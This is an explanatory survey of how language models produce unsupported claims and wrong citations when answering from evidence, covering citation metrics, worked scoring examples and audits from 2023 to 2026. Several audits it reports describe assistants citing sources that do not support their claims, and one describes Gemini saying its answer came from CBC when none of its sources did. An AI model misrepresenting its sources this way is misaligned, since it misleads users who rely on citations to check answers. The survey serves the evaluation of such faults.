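# Unsupported claims and wrong citations in answers that language models give from evidence

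## What it means for an answer to be supported by evidence

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use such models to answer questions from *evidence*, which can be documents that a user supplies, results from a search engine, or the output of some other tool. Many systems add citations so that readers can check the answer against its source.

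An answer may contain an *unsupported claim*, one that does not follow from the evidence it is checked against. An unsupported claim is a *fabrication* if nothing in the available evidence supports it. *Attribution* means linking a claim to the source meant to support it, usually through a citation. A claim is a *misattribution* if the cited source does not support it, although another available source may. Fabrications and misattributions can still be true.

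Research on the subject is recent and uses terms inconsistently. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers, over three quarters of them published after 2023, and counted 300 different evaluation metrics. Some papers use the term "citation" and others "attribution" or "quotation", often for much the same task.

### From question to cited answer

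Answering from evidence usually begins with *retrieval*, in which a program called a retriever searches a large collection of text, the corpus, for passages relevant to the question. Some retrievers match words; others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare those. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers whose metrics later work still uses. Two of ALCE's three question sets use Wikipedia as the corpus, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

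The next step is *selection*, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. ALCE retrieves 100 passages per question, but most models in 2023 could take only the top three or five. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the best retriever's top 100 passages contained 78.4% of the short answers that a full response needs, and its top five contained 56.8%. The model must omit whatever is lost in this step or supply it from memory, meaning what its parameters retain from training.

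The selected passages then go into the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Schreieder and colleagues point out that RAG alone does not produce citations, so the designer has to add a mechanism for them.

A system can add citations while it writes an answer or afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, call these two designs G-Cite and P-Cite. In G-Cite, the model produces text and citation markers in one pass, so it must choose each source before it has written the rest of the answer. In P-Cite, a second pass adds or verifies citations once the draft is complete. This second pass often runs another search for passages that match the finished sentences. It can also use the model's hidden states or attention patterns to trace a sentence to its source, as *C$^2$-Cite*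 (2026) describes.

Whether it works better to add citations after drafting (P-Cite) or while writing (G-Cite) depends on what the draft is based on and how it is scored. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any documents, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ASQA, the cited passages supported 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model was given the passages and cited them as it wrote. The answers written from memory were often correct, but they didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for a good match. Saxena and colleagues still recommend P-Cite for high-stakes uses. Averaged over their methods and datasets, human evaluators found every claim backed by its cited source in 78% of P-Cite answers and 69% of G-Cite answers. However, they ran nearly all their methods on one small, 8-billion-parameter model and adapted each dataset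 to the design it wasn't originally suited to, so the recommendation may not apply to larger systems.

A *deep research system* repeats this process many times, using one or more model-driven agents to plan, search and write a long cited report. Its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of plans, searches, notes and drafts that led to the answer.

### The "according to" test

A passage is usually said to support a sentence if it *entails* the sentence, meaning that the passage, read normally, commits its reader to what the sentence claims. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) turned this criterion into a standard that human annotators can apply, called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). A sentence *s* is attributable to a set *P* of parts of some corpus, such as paragraphs of Wikipedia, if a generic hearer would affirm "According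 to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

Their running example concerns the guitarist George Harrison. A paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", was released in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes the test, although the paragraph doesn't state his age and the reader has to subtract to find it. Support in this sense allows arithmetic and ordinary background knowledge, but annotators can differ on how much of either to allow.

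A system in conversation would more likely answer "He was 25 years old", which a reader can't judge alone because "he" could be anyone. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to the sentence's *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the sentence's meaning in context but can be understood without the earlier text. Their full definition has four conditions: the system must supply *P* along with the sentence; the sentence must be interpretable in its context; its explicature must be a declarative sentence that makes sense by itself given the time of speaking; and the explicature must pass the "according to" test.

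Annotators follow the same order. They first say whether they can interpret the output without seeing the source, because readers who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the output. They then see the source and say whether it supports *all* of the information in the output. Under the instructions, misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly changed detail makes the output "not fully attributable".

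Five annotators judged each output. On the attribution question, pairs of annotators agreed in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.79. Agreement with two expert judges, on 50 examples from each of two tasks, was lower (0.61 and 0.54). Most disagreements came from vague wording in the output or the source, such as a full name in the answer and a surname in the document, and the experts tended to judge these cases more strictly. The distinction between supported and unsupported answers is therefore somewhat unclear, and a difference of a few points between two audits may reflect how strict the judges were.

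### Truth, support and use

By design, AIS measures only whether the source supports the sentence, not whether either is true, so a wrong source can fully support a wrong claim.

Suppose the evidence is a single web page from 2019 with the sentence "On weekdays the town library opens at nine", but the library now opens at ten on weekdays. The answer "On weekdays the library opens at nine", with a citation to the page, is supported even though it is false. If the answer is instead "On weekdays the library opens at ten", with the same citation, it is true but the page doesn't support it. The answer "The library opens at nine every day" draws on the page but goes beyond it, because the page covers only weekdays.

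The third answer also raises the question of whether the model used the evidence at all. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if it is correct and the document was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the model's producing the statement.

They illustrate this with a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and another praises Berlin's night-life. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the answer was already in the model's parameters and the model then picked out a document that agrees, the citation is correct but *post-rationalised*, meaning that the model did not derive the answer from the source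 it cites. If it cites the night-life document merely because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong. A reader sees the same text whether the citation is faithful or correct but post-rationalised. Experiments can distinguish the two to some degree by changing the documents and observing how the citations change.

Rashkin and colleagues had already found, in a sanity check, that a document can support an answer written without it. They trained models to answer questions in conversation, withheld the source document from some of them when they answered, and had annotators compare the answers with that document anyway. The document supported 25.2% of the interpretable answers from the smaller model and 21.8% of those from the larger one, so these answers would have passed an audit of support. With the document in the input, the figures were 87.9% and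 87.2%. The models were small and the sample was 200 questions, but the possibility of support without use does not depend on size.

A grader needs different materials to judge support, truth and use. To judge support, the grader needs only the answer and the evidence, so *post-hoc grading*, i.e. grading finished work without rerunning or intervening in the process, can settle it. To judge truth, the grader needs a source that is better than the evidence, or at least independent of it. Use is the hardest to judge because the grader must determine whether the evidence caused the system to write what it did. The trajectory, if the grader has it, may show that the system opened a page before writing a sentence, but it does not show that the sentence would have been different without the page.

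A low citation score can also partly reflect wrong answers, because when a model answers wrongly, its citations will probably miss the right evidence too. *Citation Failure* (2025) deals with this by scoring citations only on questions that the model answered correctly.

### What papers mean by "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls all of these faults hallucination, but papers define the word differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation research, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is factually correct. They came to distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which a reader cannot verify from it. As models began to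 answer questions without a given document, researchers increasingly used the word to mean factual errors.

Both senses of "hallucination" are in current use. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the definition "plausible yet nonfactual content", while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as information "not fully grounded or verifiable". Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two senses lead to different judgements. A model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation may well call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on open-ended question answering may not, because it is true.

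They propose that an evaluator state explicitly which body of facts counts as the reference, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This clears up the Holmes case. It also makes the term narrower than one might expect, because a claim that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts counts as unknown rather than as a hallucination. Someone checking citations will usually want to catch those claims too.

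From here on, *unsupported claim* covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open. "Hallucination" appears only where a source uses it, with that source's meaning. "Correctness" also varies in meaning. In their human evaluation, Saxena and colleagues use "answer correctness" to mean that the cited sources support the answer. Their automatic "citation correctness" measure combines citation precision and recall, which they calculate against a list of correct citations fixed in advance.

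### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE measures support with two numbers. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources, taken together. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. Readers encounter more unsupported claims when recall is low and open more unhelpful sources when precision is low.

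Let a response consist of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where statement $s_i$ cites a set of passages $C_i = \{c_{i,1}, c_{i,2}, \dots\}$. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and assumes that practically every sentence needs a citation. A finer unit is the *atomic claim*, a single checkable statement split out of a longer text. Let $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ equal 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. ALCE computes $\phi$ with a classifier trained for *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another. Other evaluations use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge sometimes uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, that the grader marks as met or not met.

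A statement has recall 1 if it cites something and the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it:

$$
\text{rec}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1 .
$$

The recall of the response is the average over its statements:

$$
\text{Citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{rec}(s_i).
$$

Precision needs a test for citations that do no work. ALCE calls a citation $c_{i,j}$ *irrelevant* if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it:

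$$
\phi(c_{i,j},\, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}),\, s_i) = 1 .
$$

A citation has precision 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant; otherwise it has precision 0. The average now runs over citations:

$$
\text{Citation precision} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{prec}(c_{i,j})}{\sum_{i} |C_i|}.
$$

Because recall must be 1, when the cited passages together don't fully support a statement, every citation on it scores 0, even one that supports half of the statement.

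### Four sentences, scored

In an invented example, a model receives two passages and a question about the Harlow footbridge. Passage 1 reads, "The engineer Ada Brandt designed the Harlow footbridge, a steel arch that opened in 1932." Passage 2 reads, "Ada Brandt grew up in Leeds and later taught at the technical college there." The model answers in four sentences.

| Sentence | Cites | Do the cited passages support it? | Recall | Precise citations |
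|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Harlow footbridge opened in 1932. | passage 1 | yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. The designer of the Harlow footbridge grew up in Leeds. | passages 1 and 2 | yes, but only jointly | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 3. The Harlow footbridge is a steel arch. | passage 2 | no, though passage 1 would | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 4. A storm closed the Harlow footbridge for a month in 1987. | nothing | no | 0 | none to count |
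| Whole answer | | | 2/4 | 3/4 |

Sentence 2 shows why the test for irrelevance has two parts. Passage 1 names the designer but not her home town, and passage 2 gives the home town of an Ada Brandt without mentioning a bridge. Neither passage entails the sentence alone, but removing either would leave the sentence without full support, so neither citation is irrelevant and both count as precise.

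Sentence 3 is a misattribution, and its citation is the only one of the four that fails. Citing passage 1 instead would raise precision to 4/4 and recall to 3/4. Sentence 4 has no citation, which lowers recall but does not affect precision. Suppose the storm did happen and the local newspaper reported it. Sentence 4 is then true, but it is still a fabrication with respect to these two passages. All four sentences are then true, so a grader who checked only truth would give full marks to an answer with a citation recall of one half.

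Small changes in the scoring rules change the figures. *CiteEval* (2025) distinguishes scoring all statements that require a citation from scoring only those that have one, because users may look only at the cited ones. Scoring only cited statements excludes sentence 4 and raises recall from 2/4 to 2/3, though the answer is the same. Adding an irrelevant citation to sentence 1, such as passage 2, would lower precision to 3/5. If the added citation were instead to a third passage that also gave the year 1932, ALCE would accept both citations, because its designers did not want to penalize writers who back an important claim twice. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for writing fact-checking articles, uses a stricter rule, under which a sentence counts as precise only if removing any one of its sources would leave it unsupported. With the duplicate citation, sentence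 1 would not count as precise under that rule.

ALCE's precision measure can reject citations that a human grader would accept, a limitation that Gao and colleagues discuss. Suppose the sentence "The Harlow footbridge is a steel arch and opened in 1932" cites passage 1, which entails the whole sentence, and another passage that gives only the date. ALCE marks the second passage irrelevant because it does not entail the sentence by itself and is not needed alongside passage 1. A human grader would accept the citation because the passage supports part of the sentence, but the classifier has no category for partial support.

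On samples from two of the question sets, ALCE's judgements matched those of human judges 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The humans agreed with ALCE on 66.1% of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. ALCE's recall score is therefore more trustworthy than its precision score, and a modest difference in precision between two systems deserves some suspicion.

An answer can score high on both recall and precision and still be poor. Gao and colleagues tested this by copying the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and citing that passage. Recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the responses contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's ordinary answers. ALCE detects this problem only because it scores the content of the answer separately.

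A system can also try to improve its citations directly. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the one with the best automatic citation recall was kept. On ASQA this raised the automatic score from 75.3 to 83.9, but the gain was roughly half as large when people scored the answers, from 74.7 to 79.3. The system in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* has an auditor that adds citations to uncited sentences and removes redundant citations. It reached a recall of 0.339 and a precision of 0.337, against 0.240 and 0.223 for the baseline. Such repairs can give the reader a source that supports the sentence, but neither recall nor precision measures whether the sentence came from that source.

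## Whether linked pages support the answers that cite them

Most of the measurements so far come from research set-ups that use a fixed collection of passages. Public products search the open web and can cite any page they find. Their citations may lead to a dead link, a page on another subject, or a relevant page that lacks the claim. Since 2023, auditors have checked for these faults using paid annotators, journalists and judge models. Some counted sentences, while others counted references or whole answers. This choice affects the results as much as the quality of the systems does.

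### Search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four products that answered queries in prose with inline citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The scores are for answers collected between late February and late March 2023, and the products have long since changed.

Each system received the same 1,450 queries, drawn from 12 sets. Seven sets were past Google queries, sorted by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers (a paragraph, a list, a table or nothing). The other five were essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, debate topics written by a language model, how-to queries, and two batches of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For one batch, the team queried the systems as soon as a question appeared, before a search engine could have indexed the thread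 and its answers.

The 34 annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had to pass a qualification round. They first rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5. They then set aside the few sentences that make no statement about the outside world, such as questions to the user, and applied the "according to" test to each remaining sentence and its cited pages together. Each of these sentences needed a citation, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Finally, they judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. A citation that gave partial support counted towards precision only if the sentence's citations fully supported it together and none did so alone. One person annotated each answer, except in a sample of 250 answers that three people annotated. Pairs of these annotators agreed more than 82% of the time on every kind of judgement.

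| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Mean of the four | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The paper's headline figure, a mean recall of 51.5%, describes none of the four systems well. YouChat often gave no citations, and without it the mean is 65.0%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, which the other systems rarely did.

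Recall varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google queries with a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that retrieval explains the gap, because the system still writes an answer when no page answers the question directly, and more of its sentences lack support.

They also report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, and conclude that the answers that seem most helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. The four pairs of averages in the table above give exactly this correlation, so it is a correlation across four systems rather than thousands of answers, and the systems' average usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28 points. It doesn't show that, within one system, answers rated more useful had worse citations.

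Their explanation for the pattern is still plausible. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it had found. The citations were accurate but the answer didn't address the question, much as in Gao and colleagues' test with copied sentences. Bing Chat's wording was by far the closest to its sources, and across the four systems closer wording went with higher precision (a correlation of 0.80, again from four points).

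### Medical answers and the unit of counting

Medical researchers have also audited citations, partly because patients are poorly placed to check them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a clinical tool with retrieval, returned to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they state that they did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

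*Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* reports both whether GPT-4's references were real and whether they supported the content. Of 3,250 references, 2,867 (88.2%) were real, and 2,746 of those supported the content. That is 95.8% of the real references but 84.5% of all references, and the second rate is the one that applies to a patient who clicks on a link.

SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested individual medical statements against the sources that the models cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even for models with retrieval. An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is supported, which is a much harder standard to meet than support for a single statement.

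The two rates come apart quickly. Suppose that each statement has support with probability $p$, independently of the others. An answer of $n$ statements is then fully supported with probability

$$
P(\text{all } n \text{ statements supported}) = p^n .
$$

If each statement has support with probability $p = 0.9$, independently of the others, then all the statements in an answer with $n = 10$ have support with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. An auditor could therefore correctly report either that 90% of statements have support or that about 65% of answers contain at least one unsupported statement.

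| Statements with support | Answers of 5 statements fully supported | Answers of 10 | Answers of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | less than 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Longer answers therefore score worse when an auditor counts fully supported answers, even if each statement is just as likely to be supported. For 90% of its ten-statement answers to be fully supported, a system must support about 99% of its statements.

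The assumption that statements are supported independently of one another is probably a poor one, because a failed search may leave several statements in the same answer without support. Suppose each answer has ten statements and 90% of all statements are supported. The share of answers that are fully supported could be 90%, if all the unsupported statements are in a tenth of the answers, or zero, if every answer contains one. An audit should therefore report the share of statements that are supported, the share of answers that are fully supported, and the length of the answers.

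Counting sources gives yet another figure. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* counts each source once per answer and grades it conservatively against all the claims attributed to it. If an answer cites a source for four statements and the source supports three, the source receives one grade, "partially supported", whereas a count of statements would record three successes and one failure.

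### News questions put to four assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, counts whole answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches. The organisers chose them because many of the broadcasters had covered the subject, not because they were hard. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

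Journalists from the broadcasters reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For sourcing, they judged whether the sources the assistant provided supported the claims in the answer, and recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it materially affected the answer, or if the answer had no direct link to a specific page. The percentages below are calculated from the study's raw counts. Where a row adds up to less than 100%, the rest are answers that the reviewer could not rate.

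| Assistant | Significant sourcing issues | Some issues | No issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% | 29% | 54% |
| Copilot | 15% | 23% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| All answers | 31% | 25% | 42% |

Gemini dominates the average, as YouChat did in 2023. Without Gemini, 18% of the answers had significant sourcing issues. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini set out the key factors "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request for CBC sources by naming CBC without using its reporting. If that is right, people who don't name a preferred source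 would see this fault less often. But all four assistants received the same request, and only Gemini regularly responded this way.

Gemini was no less accurate than the others. Each assistant had significant accuracy problems, including inaccurate quotations, in 18% to 22% of its answers. Checking only facts would have shown the four to be about equal and hidden the largest difference between them.

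The other assistants failed in more ordinary ways. ChatGPT answered a question about China's exports with many figures that appeared in neither of the sources it cited, so the Swiss journalist reviewing the answer could hardly check them. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and linked part of the answer to a Wikipedia page about Yle. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer on the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them in the text. The other six included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle's reviewers call references "ceremonial citations" when they give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

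The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among BBC answers, the share with significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot. ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved, ending between 10% and 15%, while Gemini stayed at about 47%. Some of the improvement may have come from the questions, because the organisers of the later round had to set them further in advance and so probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which would, if anything, understate the improvement. The samples were also small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

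The reviewers worked for the publishers whose material the assistants used, and the EBU cites the results to argue for regulation. Reviewers could still have been strict with all four assistants, because hiding the assistants' names only protects against favouring one over another.

### Links that open and claims that fail

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated the check and applied it to long reports. They gave 14 language models a web search tool and research questions from two existing benchmarks, and instructed them to cite in a set format. The models wrote in Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks links and headings with fixed symbols. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, parsed each report into a tree of its parts and extracted the citations, whether they appeared as links, numbers or footnotes.

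The parser then split the text into sentences and matched them with citations. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, because models often use one reference to cover several sentences. The result was a list of pairs, each with one sentence and one cited page, and every pair went through three separate tests:

- *Link Works* passes if the page returns readable content. It fails on missing pages, paywalls, blocked access and timeouts. No language model takes part.
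- *Relevant Content* passes if a judge model decides that the page addresses the same topic as the sentence. The judge sees at most 5,000 characters of the page.
- *Fact Check* passes if a judge model finds the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence supported by the page or consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is uncertain.

The team calibrated the Fact Check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, a small sample for a test that the paper's main result depends on.

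| Model | Queries with a cited report | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
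| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

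Results on the first two tests are a poor guide to results on the third. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links opened and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of its pairs passed Fact Check. Someone who only opened a few links and glanced at the headlines would miss these failures. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

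The paper reports 130 queries, but the success rates fit 30 queries per model. A rate of 16.7% is 5 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives it. If each model did get 30 queries, Pixtral Large's score for support is based on five reports, and small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how much the agent could search by capping its tool calls at seven levels from 2 to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of supported claims fell fairly steadily from 80.0% to 57.9%. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 78.6% at 2 calls to 45.9% at 10, changed little up to 100, and then dropped to 16.7% at 150. The "approximately 42%" in the paper's abstract is the average of the two models' total drops in percentage points. At every level, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were relevant.

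They attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model finds good pages but mixes up what each contains. The experiment shows the decline more clearly than its cause, because a report written after 150 calls may also make more detailed claims than one written after two, and detailed claims are harder to support. The conditions also seem to differ from those of the main comparison, in which only 83.9% of Opus 4.6's cited pages were relevant, so it's unsafe to compare the two sets of results directly.

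### Better systems or different counts

The same text can score anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the scoring rules. In an invented example, a paragraph has three sentences and one citation, at the end of the third, and the cited page supports only that sentence. Under the rules that Liu and colleagues used, the first two sentences have no citation, so recall is 1/3, and the only citation supports its sentence, so precision is 1/1. Under the rules of Onweller and colleagues, the citation applies to all three sentences, so one of the three sentence-citation pairs passes. A count of fully supported answers gives 0. A journalist on the EBU study would have given the whole answer one rating, depending on how much the first two sentences mattered.

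When a sentence needed two sources, like the one about the footbridge designer, the 2023 rules credited both citations. Onweller and colleagues instead test each page alone against the whole sentence, so a strict judge would fail both.

Because of these rules, we can't safely conclude that citations got worse between 2023 and 2026. Mean precision was 74.5% in 2023, while in 2026 the best of 14 models reached 76.8% and most fell below 60%. The tasks also differed, since the 2026 models wrote long reports on questions that need many sources and the 2023 systems mostly answered search queries.

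Perplexity appears in both the 2023 audit and the EBU study. In 2023, its citations did not fully support 31% of its sentences. In 2025, 15% of its answers had significant sourcing issues. Comparing these figures directly could understate any improvement, because the first counts sentences with any gap in support and the second counts answers with a serious one. If each sentence's support were independent of the others', the 2023 system would have produced a fully supported five-sentence answer only about 15% of the time, whereas reviewers in 2025 found no sourcing issue in 54% of answers. Perplexity probably improved, perhaps by a lot, but the two studies don't show by how much, because they used different graders and questions and the journalists did not check each answer sentence by sentence.

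Comparisons within one audit are more reliable because the questions and graders stay the same. The gap of almost 58 points in recall between perplexity.ai and YouChat reflects differences between the products. So does most of the gap between Gemini and the other three assistants, though the prompt may explain part of it. The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is too large to be due to chance, but Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model may score text higher when it resembles its own. The two BBC rounds come closest to a fair test of change over time.

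Even within one audit, a ranking of search engines holds only for the questions tested. In the 2023 audit of four search engines, average recall was 19 points lower on essay questions than on short factual queries, nearly twice the gap between the first- and third-ranked engines.

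## Claims that go beyond the documents supplied

When a model searches the open web, an unsupported claim may result from a bad search. To see what models do with evidence they already have, researchers choose the documents in advance and put them in the input. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers this way, six for each of 2,965 inputs, and had people mark the words that the documents contradict or don't support.

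The inputs cover three tasks. For question answering (989 inputs), a model received an everyday question and three retrieved passages, with instructions to rely strictly on the passages and to decline if they lacked the answer. For data-to-text writing (1,033), it received a structured record of a restaurant or bar from the review site Yelp, with up to three customer reviews, and had to write an overview of 100 to 200 words. The prompt for this task included the sentence "Don't make up information." For summarisation (943), it received a news article.

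Six models from 2023 wrote the answers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B.

### Marking the words

Two annotators marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a fault, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were faulty.

Annotators labelled a marked run of words as a *conflict* if it contradicted the document or changed its meaning, and as *baseless information* if it added something the document didn't support. They also labelled each case as "evident" or "subtle". For example, a wrong number is an evident conflict, and an inferred detail or sentiment is subtle baseless information. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

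One question is about how to prepare for an ultrasound. A passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks". The model's answer recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked this phrase as an evident conflict. Every part of it has a basis in the passage, but the model gave the wrong range for the best pictures.

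The table gives the share of answers with at least one marked span, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Questions | Business overviews | News summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
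| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| All six | 29.1% | 68.6% | 29.8% | 43.1% |

The high rates for business overviews partly reflect a labelling rule. Some fields in the Yelp records are "null", meaning the information is missing, and the annotators marked any text that treated "null" as "no". This rule accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in the overviews. A reader who considers "no outdoor seating" a fair reading of an empty field would judge GPT-4 much more leniently.

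The annotators added a separate flag to marked spans that were unsupported but might be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the article doesn't name. In question answering, 846 of the 2,927 marked spans (29%) have this flag. Niu and colleagues still count these spans as faults because models often get such details wrong and their stored knowledge may be out of date.

### Where the error sits, and what caused it

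Word-level labels show where in an answer the faults occur. In question answering and summarisation, faulty spans are more common towards the end. In business overviews, they are relatively more common in the first half, often where the model describes attributes of the business. Longer answers contain more of them.

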